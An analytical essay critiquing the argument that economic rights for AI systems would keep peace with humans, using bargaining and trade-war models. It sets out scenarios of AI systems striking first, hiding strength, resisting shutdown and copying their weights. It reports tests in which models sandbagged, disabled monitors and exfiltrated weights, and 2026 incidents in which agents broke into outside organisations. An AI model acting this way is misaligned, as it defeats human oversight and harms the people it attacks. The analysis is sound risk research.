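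How much trust this requires depends on how much trade is worth. Let *V* be the long-run value of trade to each side and *p* the chance that the other side will attack. Trading brings (1 − p)V on average, and attacking brings 1,000p + 5,000(1 − p). Trading is the better choice if

p < (V − 5,000) / (V − 4,000)

| Long-run value of trade | Highest chance of attack at which trading is still better |
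| --- | --- |
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 5,500 | 33% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

If trade were worth a total of 5,001, its value after 1,667 rounds, a side that saw even a 1% chance of being attacked should attack first. A side could trade with an opponent it strongly distrusted if the total were 10,000.

Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be large enough to make cooperation the natural choice. They appeal to risk dominance, which in a game like this favours the choice that does better on average when the other side is equally likely to cooperate or attack. In this game, trade is risk-dominant only if it is worth more than 6,000, which takes over 2,000 rounds. Their appendix describes three rounds of trade as risk-dominant, but the numbers there produce a tie. Trading brings either 12 or 0, and attacking brings either 10 or 2, so both average 6. The error is small, since slightly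 larger gains would break the tie, but it shows that peace requires trade to be worth much more than the minimum needed to beat an attack.

Law could help by making each side less afraid of the other. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI system's contract just because trade would be good for peace, and companies will not give obsolete models bank accounts unless they have to. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting economic rights would signal that humans intended to trade. The signal would be more convincing if humans granted the rights early, to systems too weak to demand them, because humans would be giving up unpaid work they could have had. An AI system would find it harder to reassure people, because its honest trading might be a pretence.

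Reputation might make formal rights unnecessary. In *44*, a podcast interview with Salib, Filan (2025) pointed out that companies often treat customers well because angry customers complain in public. Going to court can cost more than the goods are worth, as it would have for a phone stolen from Filan. He estimated that his own informal arrangements work about 80% of the time.

Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot but thought it depends on background law. He asked Filan to imagine Apple trying to do business if anyone with its passwords could lawfully empty its bank accounts. Trade based on reputation alone tends to stay small and to work best in close communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. The models in Andon Labs' vending competition broke agreements even though they dealt with each other repeatedly. This is weak evidence for Salib's view because the competition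 had a fixed end.

### Whether human work would still be worth buying

Trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein explain this with a tax lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour, and an accountant, Betty. Betty would take an hour to prepare Alice's tax return and would charge $300. Alice could do it herself in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower. Betty has a comparative advantage in preparing tax returns because she gives up less by doing them.

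The same could be true of an AI system whose goal is to find prime numbers and that is better than people at all the work this involves. If it used its processors to control repair robots, it would have fewer left for finding primes. It might do better to hire people to maintain its servers and pay them with something it can produce with little processing, such as a vaccine formula. The more primes the system could find in an hour of processing, the more it would gain by hiring people.

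People may also remain better than AI systems at some jobs for a while. Salib and Goldstein mention work that requires manual dexterity and work for which training data is scarce. They also speculate that systems trained on human writing might prefer to have people do certain tasks. They do not expect people to keep many of these advantages forever, so they rely on comparative advantage for the long run.

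Comparative advantage no longer favours trade if human workers use up the same resource that limits the AI system. Alice's time is limited, but a system can copy itself and is more likely to run short of chips or energy. People don't need AI chips to live, so a system that is short of chips can save chips by hiring people. But people do need energy, including for food and heating. If a system is short of energy and can do the repairs with less of it than a human worker needs to live, hiring people wastes energy. Salib and Goldstein recognise that such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

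The same problem arises with land. Suppose a technician saves a system $60,000 worth of computing a year, and the land and energy needed to support her would earn $40,000 in another use. A system that controlled the land would be better off keeping her. But if it could earn $80,000 by covering the land with solar panels, it would be better off without her.

The supply of chips is also linked to the supply of energy. A system that is short of chips can build more factories and data centres, which need land and electricity. Over a few years, a shortage of chips could therefore turn into a demand for the resources that people live on. But a system could also relieve an energy shortage by inventing a better reactor, as suggested in an earlier draft of the argument for AI rights, so competition with people for these resources could rise or fall.

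Horses are an uncomfortable precedent for human workers. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. They could still pull ploughs, but once farmers had tractors, the work was usually not worth the feed. Unlike horses, people can own land, and they could live on the rent for as long as AI systems kept paying it.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee peace, because it shows only that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than taking the other party's resources. Suppose Alice saves $200 a year by hiring Betty to do her tax returns. At a 5% discount rate, those savings are worth about $4,000 today. If Alice could rob Betty of $100,000 without risk, she would gain far more than she lost by ending the trade. The police and her conscience give her much stronger reasons not to rob Betty than the savings do.

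Trade gives AI systems a reason for peace only if human work is worth a good deal to them and its value does not fall far behind the value of what people own. Some arguments for peace do not require this, because they rely on AI systems' need for secure property when dealing with each other.

### Evidence from towns, voters and countries

Salib and Goldstein support their model with research on trade and violence between people. They cite a 1999 survey by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider, which found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. Counting studies is a crude method because many of them use similar data. However, several individual studies are relevant to particular parts of the argument.

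In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), the economist Saumitra Jha studied religious riots in South Asia. In the Middle Ages, Muslim merchants had an advantage in Indian Ocean shipping, and Hindus in port towns profited by working with them. Jha found that these former ports had about a fifth as many Hindu–Muslim riots as otherwise similar towns between 1850 and 1950, although their populations were more mixed. Between 1950 and 1995 they were still only half as prone to riots, even though Europeans had long since ended the Muslim merchants' dominance of overseas trade. Jha argues that the trade had left behind local institutions and habits that kept the peace.

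This gives some support to the idea that early trade between people and AI systems could have lasting effects. But Jha's explanation depends on the source of profit being impossible to copy or steal, which may not hold for trade with AI systems. The Muslim merchants' advantage was their overseas connections, which their neighbours would have destroyed by attacking them. AI developers, however, are trying to copy human skills, and an attacker could seize a working data centre.

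Jha and Moses Shayo ran a randomised experiment, *Valuing Peace* (2019), which avoids the problem that peaceful towns may differ from violent ones in other ways. Before the 2015 Israeli election, they gave Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to a random subset of about 1,300 voters and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. The messages to the traders did not mention politics. Support for parties that favoured the peace process was roughly five percentage points higher among the traders than in the control group.

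The Israeli assets had about the same effect as the Palestinian ones. Owning something that a war would damage may therefore matter as much as doing business with the other side, which is a reason to let AI systems own property. But the participants seem to have changed their votes partly because following the market made them more aware of the damage conflict does. A capable AI system would probably have worked that out already, so giving it shares might not change its mind in the same way.

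War between countries is more like the situation that Salib and Goldstein model, because no court can reliably punish a country for attacking. In *The Kantian Peace* (1999), the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett examined pairs of countries from 1885 to 1992. They measured the trade between each pair as a share of each country's economy and used the figure for the less dependent country, because it has less to lose from a fight. Pairs that depended more on trade had fewer militarised disputes, which include threats of force as well as fighting. In a later book, they estimated that a substantial increase in dependence (one standard deviation) reduced the yearly risk of a dispute by about 40%.

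Barbieri reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Economic Interdependence* (1996), which covers 1870 to 1938. Moderate trade between two countries seemed to reduce the risk of disputes, particularly if they depended on each other about equally, but extensive trade increased it. The disagreement comes partly from measurement, because Barbieri used a country's trade with a particular partner as a share of its total trade. By that measure, but not by Oneal and Russett's, a country that trades very little can seem to depend heavily on a neighbour.

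It is also hard to tell whether trade causes peace or peace causes trade, because merchants avoid places where they expect fighting. When Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) estimated both effects together, they found that conflict reduced trade but not that trade reduced conflict. Oneal and Russett, with Håvard Hegre, later replied that trade still promoted peace once the analysis properly accounted for countries' size and distance from each other.

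*Make Trade Not War?* (2008), by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, may be the most relevant of these studies to AI. Using data on military conflicts from 1950 to 2000, they found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded more with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded more with the rest of the world. A country with many trading partners loses less by going to war with one of them. Similarly, an AI system that could buy everything it needed from other AI systems would lose less by fighting people. Letting AI systems trade with everyone might therefore make them richer while giving them less reason to keep the peace with people.

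The outcome in these studies is also much milder than the one Salib and Goldstein fear. Most militarised disputes kill few people or none, and even the winner of a major war seldom wants to get rid of the other side's population, because their work and taxes are valuable to it. An AI system that did not need human workers might not have that reason for restraint.

Extensive trade has also failed to prevent some of the worst wars. Britain and Germany were among each other's most important trading partners in 1914. One common explanation of the First World War is that German leaders feared that within a few years Russia would be too strong to defeat, and trade with Britain did not reduce that fear.

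## How a shift in resources can lead to war

If German leaders feared Russia's future strength in 1914, Russia had good reason to reassure them. A promise to use that strength moderately in the Balkans might have spared both countries a war that brought down their monarchies. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders sometimes fail to make such deals. They may disagree about who would win, because each side has military secrets and a motive to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it later. Growing AI wealth could contribute to both problems.

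### The bargaining range

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's reasoning to AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Suppose humans and AI systems dispute everything that either side owns, worth a total of 1. A war would destroy 20% of it, the winner would take the rest, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from a war.

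Any peaceful division that gives AI systems between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both sides than fighting. This is the bargaining range, and it exists because war destroys value. More generally, let *p* be the AI systems' chance of winning and *d* the share that war destroys. AI systems expect p(1 − d) from war and humans expect (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so the bargaining range is always *d* wide, and a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. (Goldstein gives the upper end of the range as (1 − p)(1 − d), apparently by mistake. That is what humans expect to get from war, so the most they would let AI systems have is 1 minus that amount.)

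The argument assumes that neither side likes to gamble, so each would accept half of everything rather than an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thinks this is true of nearly all national leaders. It might not be true of an AI system whose goal required almost all the world's computing power, because half would be of little use to it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that some agreements are better than war even for sides that like to gamble. For example, the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the damage. But the loser would still have an army and would have no reason to accept the result.

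### Wealth and fighting power

A bargaining range does not guarantee peace, because the present division of wealth may lie outside it. Let *s* be the share that AI systems own now. Adapting Powell's conditions, AI systems gain by attacking if

p(1 − d) > s

and humans gain by attacking if

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − s

If the two sides agree about *p*, the AI systems' chance of winning, at most one side can gain by attacking, since their war payoffs add up to less than 1. The danger comes from a mismatch between what a side owns and what it could win by fighting. If AI systems own 60% of resources and war destroys 20%, neither side gains by attacking as long as *p* is between 50% and 75%. Humans gain by attacking if *p* is below 50%, and the AI systems gain if it is above 75%.

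Salib and Goldstein's low-power system, which humans can reliably control, has almost no chance of winning a war, so humans gain by attacking as soon as *s* is greater than *d*. If a government could switch such systems off and seize their accounts at a cost of 1% of all wealth, humans would gain by doing so once the systems owned more than 1%. In the fast-growth case, the systems would reach that point in about ten years. A high-power system is almost certain to win, so it gains by attacking whenever humans own more than the war would destroy. War would also end future trade, so the value of that trade should count towards *d*, which could raise both thresholds considerably.

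For systems between these extremes, wealth probably affects the chance of winning. Economists often describe this with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's resources into a probability of victory. A common one is

p = s^m / (s^m + (1 − s)^m)

The number *m* measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. If *m* is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the wealth. If *m* is 3, a side with 1.5 times its opponent's wealth has odds of more than three to one in its favor.

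Suppose again that AI systems own 60% of the wealth and war destroys 20% of it. With *m* = 1, an attack is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to them, less than the 0.6 they already have. Neither side gains by attacking when *m* = 1, however wealth is divided, because each side's chance of winning equals its share of the wealth. With *m* = 3, the AI systems' chance of winning is about 77%. An attack is then worth about 0.62 to them, more than the 0.6 they have, so peace fails unless humans concede something.

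| AI systems' share | Their chance of winning (*m* = 3) | Value of an attack to AI systems | Value of an attack to humans | Who gains by attacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.80 | Neither |
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.06 | 0.74 | Humans |
| 0.4 | 23% | 0.18 | 0.62 | Humans |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 77% | 0.62 | 0.18 | AI systems |
| 0.7 | 93% | 0.74 | 0.06 | AI systems |
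| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.80 | 0.00 | Neither |

AI systems that start poor and grow rich pass through two dangerous periods. Humans gain by attacking while the systems own between about 22% and 42% of all wealth, because the systems then have enough wealth to be worth seizing but would still be likely to lose a war. The systems gain by attacking when they own between about 58% and 78%. In the fast case, the first period would last from about year 23 to year 26.

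Nobody knows what *m* would be in a conflict between humans and AI systems, or whether one number could describe it. Wealth may also be a poor predictor of fighting power. Computer attacks cost little in AISI's tests, while Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on weapons that mostly did not work.

A poorer side can also compensate by putting a larger share of its resources into fighting. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this "the paradox of power" in a 1991 article of that name. In a simple version of his model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting, and they share the total output in proportion to what each spent on fighting. If one side starts with 60 and the other with 40, each does best by spending 25 on fighting. The richer side then produces 35 and the poorer side 15, and each gets half the total, or 25.

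If that happened here, AI systems with only 30% of the wealth could have an even chance of winning. An attack would then be worth 0.4 to them, more than the 0.3 they already owned, whereas in the table the humans gain by attacking at this point. The paradox weakens when fighting is very decisive, because the richer side can gain by outspending its opponent. So a government that tracked only the AI systems' wealth could be wrong about which side had reason to attack and when.

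### Concessions that strengthen the other side

When AI systems own 60% of resources and would get about 62% by attacking, a small concession from humans should keep the peace. Powell shows that the satisfied side always prefers making such a concession to war if both sides know the odds. Humans could raise the AI systems' share to 61.7% and keep 38.3%, about twice what they would expect from fighting.

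But the concession makes the AI systems richer and, with *m* = 3, stronger. With 61.7% of the wealth, they have about an 81% chance of winning a war, so an attack is worth 64.6% of the wealth to them. Humans must keep conceding, and the systems' share rises to 64.6%, then 68.7%, then 73.1%. The demands stop at about 78%, when humans have so little left that a war would destroy more than the systems could gain. By then, humans have given up 18% of the total wealth, starting with a concession of less than 2%.

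Fearon describes this problem in disputes over territory. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and a costly war followed. Both sides might have preferred a deal that gave the Soviet Union only the islands, but Stalin had no way to make a believable promise to stop there.

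Fearon adds, however, that war requires a transfer that changes the odds abruptly. If the two sides can transfer the disputed thing in small enough pieces, they can keep adjusting the division to match the odds and avoid war, as in the example above. Humans lose a lot there by conceding every time, but they end up with 0.22, slightly more than the 0.18 they would have expected from fighting at the start.

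People can transfer some of the things AI systems might want gradually, but not others. They can give a system an hour of computing power, or a thousand hours, in exchange for a vaccine. But a system either has a copy of its own weights or does not, and a copy on hardware that it controls might let it survive a shutdown. Goldstein gives two other examples, a system's right to improve itself and an off-switch. A system that accepts an off-switch immediately becomes weaker, and it then has to trust humans not to use their new advantage in the next dispute.

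The form of payment therefore matters as well as the amount. An AI system paid in research on prime numbers gets closer to its goal without becoming much more dangerous. If it is paid the same value in processors, each payment also makes it more dangerous, which changes the terms of the next bargain.

### Preventive attack

Power can also shift without any concession, because one side is growing faster. A side that expects to be weaker later may attack while it can still win. Powell argues that the same mechanism, a large and rapid change in the balance of power, is behind this kind of preventive war, wars over strategic territory, and wars caused by the advantage of striking first.

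A two-period example shows how the problem arises even if the stronger side offers a lot. Suppose the two sides have a total of 1 to divide in each period. AI systems would have a 10% chance of winning a war in the first period and a 60% chance in the second. A war in either period destroys 20% of the total from then on, and the winner keeps the rest for good.

If humans attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in each period, or 1.44 over the two periods. If they wait, AI systems can offer them at most all the resources in the first period, which are worth 1. In the second period, AI systems are strong enough to limit humans to what they could then expect from a war, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.32, so humans do better by attacking.

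Yet both sides would prefer a deal to war. If humans took everything in the first period and half in the second, they would get 1.5 and the AI systems would get 0.5, far more than the 0.16 the systems could expect from a war now. The deal fails because once the AI systems were strong enough to demand more, they would have no reason to leave humans half. Fearon stresses that war can start this way without hatred or misunderstanding. The declining side can have reason to fight even if it expects no attack, because the peace it would have to accept later is bad enough.

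The rising side can foresee this, and Goldstein points out that it might strike first. With a 10% chance of winning, AI systems would gain little from an ordinary attack, but they might take the risk if surprise improved their chances or if they were sure that humans were about to shut them down. They could also hide their growing strength. Finally, the rising side could limit its own growth or compensate its rivals, which Fearon finds in the practice of European diplomats. In the example, if AI systems could reliably keep their later chance of winning below 45%, a large enough concession in the first period would make humans willing to wait.

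### How much growth would remove the motive

Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger, which they call the Thucydides Trap after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. It is one reason they doubt that a right not to be deleted would keep the peace. But they describe the trap as zero-sum, meaning one side gains only what the other loses, and conclude that economic rights avoid it because trade makes both sides richer.

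In the two-period example, suppose that peaceful trade multiplies the second-period total by *g*, and that humans get the gains only if they wait. AI systems still push humans down to their second-period war payoff, which is now 0.32*g*, so waiting is worth 1 + 0.32*g*. At *g* = 1.375, this equals the 1.44 that humans get by not waiting, so they prefer to wait only if trade enlarges the second-period total by more than 37.5%.

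The necessary growth depends heavily on how strong the AI systems become.

| AI systems' chance of winning in the second period | Growth in the total needed before humans prefer to wait |
| --- | --- |
| 45% | None |
| 60% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 175% |
| 90% | 450% |
| 100% | No amount is enough |

Growth of 37.5% is a reasonable hope if each period lasts a decade or two. An economy that grows by 2% a year reaches it in about 16 years, although only growth from trade with AI systems counts here. Growth of 450% is much harder to count on. If economic rights let AI systems buy enough computing power to raise their later chance of winning from 60% to 80%, trade would have to produce almost five times as much growth to compensate.

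The result also depends on how much humans get in the second-period bargain. The example assumes that AI systems take everything above the humans' war payoff. If the two sides instead split what they save by avoiding war, growth of about 5% is enough to prevent war. Humans might get such a split if the AI systems needed their goodwill, or if courts still worked well enough to protect human property.

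The assumption that all the gains from trade vanish if humans attack is more doubtful. Humans who shut down a misaligned system might train a more obedient one and keep much of what the first system had invented. If they could keep a quarter of the gains, the growth needed to deter them from attacking would rise from 37.5% to about 86%. If they could keep more than four-ninths, no amount of growth would be enough, because growth would add more to what they get by attacking than to what they get by waiting.

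Salib and Goldstein are therefore right that gains from trade can remove the motive for a preventive attack, but the gains have to be large compared with the power shift. The trap arises even when both sides could gain from cooperation. Without any growth, two periods of peace are worth a total of 2, while an early war leaves only 1.6. Humans attack anyway because nobody can guarantee them their share of the gain. Economic rights would help more if they also made that guarantee believable. An ordinary contract cannot do this if the stronger side can ignore the court.

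The speed of the shift also matters. Goldstein expects fast power shifts for three reasons: AI systems improve predictably with more data and compute, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they may begin to improve themselves. The second reason is disputed. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying ability improves smoothly.

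Wealth alone would usually shift power more slowly than a new model could, but a slow shift can be dangerous if its effects last. If the example had twenty periods instead of two, with no growth, a single lasting rise in the AI systems' chance of winning from 10% to 12% would be enough to make humans prefer an immediate attack. The systems can compensate humans generously only in the first period, while humans lose something from their reduced power in each of the other nineteen.

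History gives reason for some caution about these calculations, which include only the balance of power. Fearon concludes that fear of Russia made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but probably did not cause the war by itself. At the start of the crisis, they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Humans might likewise attack AI systems without intending a war, for instance by freezing their assets in the belief that the systems would not resist.

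### Disagreement about who would win

So far both sides have known the odds. If each side is too optimistic about winning, the bargaining range can disappear. For example, if war destroys 20% of the resources, AI systems think they have a 65% chance of winning, and humans think the systems have only a 35% chance, each side expects to get 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the original resources from war. No division can give both sides that much. With a loss of 20%, no peaceful deal is acceptable to both sides if the systems' estimate of their own chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points above the humans' estimate of it.

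Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large gaps between the two sides' estimates of their chances of victory. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, so there is no record to consult. Much of the fighting might be digital, with weapons that nobody has used on a large scale. Nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, and developers cannot read a system's plans from its weights. Some people also assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools, and would put the human chance of victory at 100%.

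Rivals can find it hard to share information about their strength, because revealing an advantage can weaken it. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. The Russians underestimated the Japanese army, and Japanese leaders were willing to compromise, but the Japanese could not show how they expected to win without making victory less likely. An AI system that had found a way into a power grid would have the same problem, because proving it to the grid's operators would let them repair the flaw.

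Wealth could reduce these misjudgments or make them worse, depending on how visible it is. Humans can get some idea of what AI systems could afford from property listed in public registers, but computing power rented through dozens of companies would be hard to count. Economic rights might therefore help a little if they made AI systems' holdings more visible.

Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, which seems sensible because tests can correct a mistaken belief about who would win a war. But better information does not always prevent war, partly because it cannot make either side's promises trustworthy. Powell notes that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted and went to war when it became more certain. Accurate tests might similarly convince a government that an AI system would soon be too strong to control.

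A large advantage to striking first can also eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose that AI systems would win 65% of the time if they attacked first and 35% if humans did. Each side could then expect 0.52 by attacking first, as when both were too optimistic, but here neither is mistaken. In the attack game that Salib and Goldstein start with, the advantage is as large as possible because a lone attacker always wins. It keeps five-sixths of the original total, and no division can give both sides that much.

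Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are ever this large between countries. He compares the situation to that of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, and notes that repeated dealings do not help because the victim never gets to retaliate. Repetition helps in Salib and Goldstein's trading game only because they let trade become worth more than a successful attack. Fearon thinks that between countries, the advantage of surprise mostly makes other problems worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept. The advantage may be larger in a conflict with AI systems, since a computer attack often works only until the defender notices it, and humans might need only a few minutes to shut down a system that had made no copies of itself.

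Goldstein's last concern is that humans and AI systems would find it hard to limit a war. Countries often respect conventional limits, such as borders or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, because each side has civilians to protect. AI systems may have neither civilians nor cities, and their data centres may be in human cities. The difficulty of limiting a war is a good reason to fear one, but in the bargaining model it is also a reason to expect fewer wars. If both sides know that a war could not be limited, they expect it to destroy more, so there are more deals that both prefer to fighting.

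### What kind of income fuels fighting

The models treat wealth as a single quantity, but research on civil wars suggests that its source matters. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) compared Colombian municipalities that produced coffee with those that produced oil. World prices for both changed sharply during the civil war, for reasons that had little to do with local fighting.

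When coffee prices fell by about two-thirds in the late 1990s and early 2000s, violence rose more in the places that grew more coffee. When oil prices rose, violence increased in the places that produced oil. So fighting resulted from a loss of income in one case and a gain in the other.

Dube and Vargas attribute the difference to how many workers each product needs. Coffee needs many, so a high price raises wages, and workers give up more income if they leave the farm to join an armed group. Oil needs few, so a high price does little for local wages, but it brings local governments more money, which armed groups can extort. In oil areas, higher prices also led to more kidnappings of politicians and community leaders.

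*This Mine Is Mine!* (2017), by Nicolas Berman, Mathieu Couttenier, Dominic Rohner and Mathias Thoenig, similarly found that fighting increased around African mines when the world price of their minerals rose. The study covered 14 minerals from 1997 to 2010. The long rise in mineral prices might explain up to a quarter of the average violence in African countries over that period. Armed groups that gained control of a mining area went on to fight more elsewhere, which suggests that income from the mines paid for further attacks.

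These are two of the better-known studies in a field with mixed results. Graeme Blair, Darin Christensen and Aaron Rudkin combined 46 natural experiments in 2021 and found that, on average, changes in commodity prices had no clear effect on conflict. But higher prices for labour-intensive crops reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and easily looted minerals increased it.

No one has tested whether anything similar holds for AI systems, so applying these findings to them is an inference. The closest equivalent of coffee would be income from services that customers can stop buying. An AI system that sells vaccine designs to hospitals would lose that income if it attacked them, and humans who shut it down would lose the vaccines. In the bargaining model, such income makes *d* large. Data centres, mines and land are more like oil, because whoever seizes them can keep collecting the income.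 They make *d* small, and if the income pays for weapons or computing power, they also change *p*.

On this reasoning, two equally rich AI systems could pose quite different risks. A system that lived on fees would have more to lose from war, and less that others could steal, than one that had spent its fees on chips and land. Unfortunately, owning assets is also the more reliable way for AI systems to become rich, because their copies compete with each other for work, which lowers their fees.

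Part of the explanation from Colombia may not apply to AI systems. A coffee picker who joins an armed group has to stop picking coffee, but an AI system can assign some copies to paying customers and others to preparing an attack. Well-paid work would therefore not keep it too busy to fight. It would lose earnings only to the extent that the two groups of copies competed for the same processors, or that customers found out and left.

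## Whether economic rights raise or lower total risk

An AI system that could serve customers and prepare an attack at the same time might become more dangerous as it saved money. Salib and Goldstein accept much of this objection to economic rights, since wealth could let AI systems gather the resources to defeat humanity. But they argue that if rights made any difference to the total risk, they would be more likely to reduce it than to increase it.

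### When rights would matter

Salib and Goldstein consider the three classes of power in turn. A high-power system could defeat humanity whatever the law said, so rights would not change the outcome. A low-power system poses no catastrophic danger for rights to reduce, and they think a little money would not make it dangerous. They argue that a system that could threaten humanity just by saving up some extra resources was never low-power, because even without rights it could persuade people to help it, make promises in return for resources, or copy itself across the internet.

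Rights would therefore matter mainly for moderate-power systems. In the attack game, each side does best by attacking, so conflict is practically certain without rights, and rights cannot make it any more likely. At worst they delay it. Rights can then add to the danger only by making the later conflict worse, which requires three conditions:

1. The system is moderate-power when it receives rights.
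2. It can use its rights to gain a meaningful amount of power.
3. It gains so much that it becomes high-power, and no longer risks much by attacking or benefits from trade.

If all three hold, the delay is disastrous, because humans would have had some chance of beating the original system but would have none against the later one. If they had beaten the original, they might have decided not to build another.

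Salib and Goldstein think a system would have to be extremely powerful to meet the third condition. To disregard what a war would use up or destroy, it would need cheap weapons that killed people without damaging anything it wanted to keep. It would also have to win before humans could destroy their own data centres and power stations. To have no use for trade, it would need practically unlimited time, computing power and energy, because otherwise it could save some of them by paying people to work.

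This standard seems too strict. As Salib and Goldstein say themselves, an attack is worthwhile if it brings more than peace would, even if the attacker suffers losses. In the bargaining model, a system with a 90% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of all resources can expect 72% of them from attacking. If it owns less than that, it gains by attacking despite a 10% risk of defeat, leaving aside the trade it would lose. Rights can therefore increase the danger well before a system becomes high-power.

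Their answer about low-power systems also has a gap. If every system that money would make dangerous counts as moderate-power, then giving rights to low-power systems is harmless by definition. But some of the systems reclassified as moderate-power would never have attacked without money, because they expected to lose, so conflict without rights is not practically certain for them.

### The expected loss

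A simple test combines the two effects of rights. Let *q* be the probability of a conflict between humans and AI systems, and *w* the probability that humans lose it. The chance that humans are defeated is q × w, and rights raise the risk when this product is higher with them than without them. If the subscript 0 stands for a world without rights and 1 for a world with them, rights reduce the risk only if

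q₁ < q₀ × w₀ / w₁

Suppose humans would lose 30% of conflicts with a moderate-power system that had no rights. The table shows how far rights must reduce the probability of conflict before total risk falls, both if the system's wealth doubles its chance of winning and if it makes the system certain to win.

| Probability of conflict without rights | Limit if *w* rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | Limit if *w* rises from 0.3 to 1 |
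| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% | 15% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

If conflict was otherwise certain, economic rights can leave humans with no chance of winning a war and still lower the total risk, as long as they make war unlikely enough. If conflict was only 20% likely without them, rights that make the AI system invincible lower the total risk only if they prevent more than two-thirds of the conflicts that would have happened.

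Not every AI system with economic rights would become high-power. Suppose rights reduce the probability of conflict to 10% while a system stays at moderate power, but conflict is certain if it becomes high-power. If conflict would be certain without rights, granting them lowers total risk as long as the system has less than about a 28% chance of becoming high-power. If conflict would be 20% likely without rights, that chance must be below about 3%.

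The test is somewhat unfair to rights because it counts only defeats, and humans would also suffer in a war they won. If such a war were a fifth as bad as a defeat, the limit in the top right of the table would rise from 30% to 44%, and the 6% limit to about 9%. The test also treats a defeat in 30 years as no better than a defeat today. Most people would value the years in between, and researchers could use them to learn how to give AI systems the goals people want, although the AI systems could use the time too.

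Granting economic rights is riskiest when an AI system is weak but money would make it dangerous. Suppose that a system without money has a 5% chance of getting into a conflict and a 2% chance of winning it, so the chance of a human defeat is 0.1%. If wealth raised its chance of winning to 30%, rights would have to reduce the chance of conflict to about 0.3% to keep the total risk from rising. If the chance of conflict were 10%, the chance of defeat would be 3%, thirty times the original.

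### How likely conflict is without rights

Salib and Goldstein's conclusion depends heavily on the first row of the table, in which conflict is certain. Two studies they cite provide some evidence that AI systems would resist replacement. Researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable the software that monitored them, and copied what they took to be their own weights to outside servers. The tests were contrived, so they are better evidence that resistance is possible than that it is nearly certain.

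The certainty comes partly from a broad definition of attack, which includes any shutdown or retraining. Companies routinely do both, and OpenAI has retired GPT-4 and several later models without a fight. On this definition, conflict is very common, but humans have won every time, so *w* is tiny. If conflict means a war that humans might well lose, *w* is larger and *q* is smaller. Multiplying the *q* from the first definition by the *w* from the second would exaggerate the risk of a world without rights.

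Salib and Goldstein could fairly reply that the retired models were too weak to resist. But a stronger model might not fight either, if it expected to lose or if its goals were so close to its developer's that it would give up little by being retrained. It might also hide its goals so well that the developer saw no reason to replace it, though this could postpone the conflict until the model had a better chance of winning.

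No one has a good estimate of *q*. Someone who gave equal weight to certain conflict and to a 20% chance of it should use the average, 60%. To lower total risk, rights that made the system invincible would then have to bring the probability of conflict below 18%, which is a demanding target for an untried policy.

The philosopher Tyler John has praised Salib and Goldstein's article but fears that people would in fact face the three dangerous conditions. He is probably right about the first two. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting rights before or as systems reach moderate power, so moderately powerful systems would hold them. They also expect trade to create enormous wealth, and the better the trade works, the more power a system can buy. The third condition is harder to judge. A system that cannot access its own weights cannot retrain itself, however rich it is, and its developer may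 release a stronger model before the system has saved much.

Some opponents would grant rights only to systems that people could confidently call aligned. This would be safer than granting rights to every system, but it would offer the incentive to the systems that need it least. The case for rights is about systems whose goals humans do not share or cannot check.

### What systems can do without owning anything

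In 2026, AI systems that owned nothing did real damage. In July, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lopušek writes in the Slovak blog post *Sme pripravení na nové virtuálne entity v našich životoch?* that OpenAI had turned off the models' safety limits to measure how well they could attack software, and relied on network settings rather than physical separation to keep them off the internet. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into several real organisations during badly configured tests. AISI later found that GPT-6 Astra, with some of its safeguards off, sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assignment without being told to.

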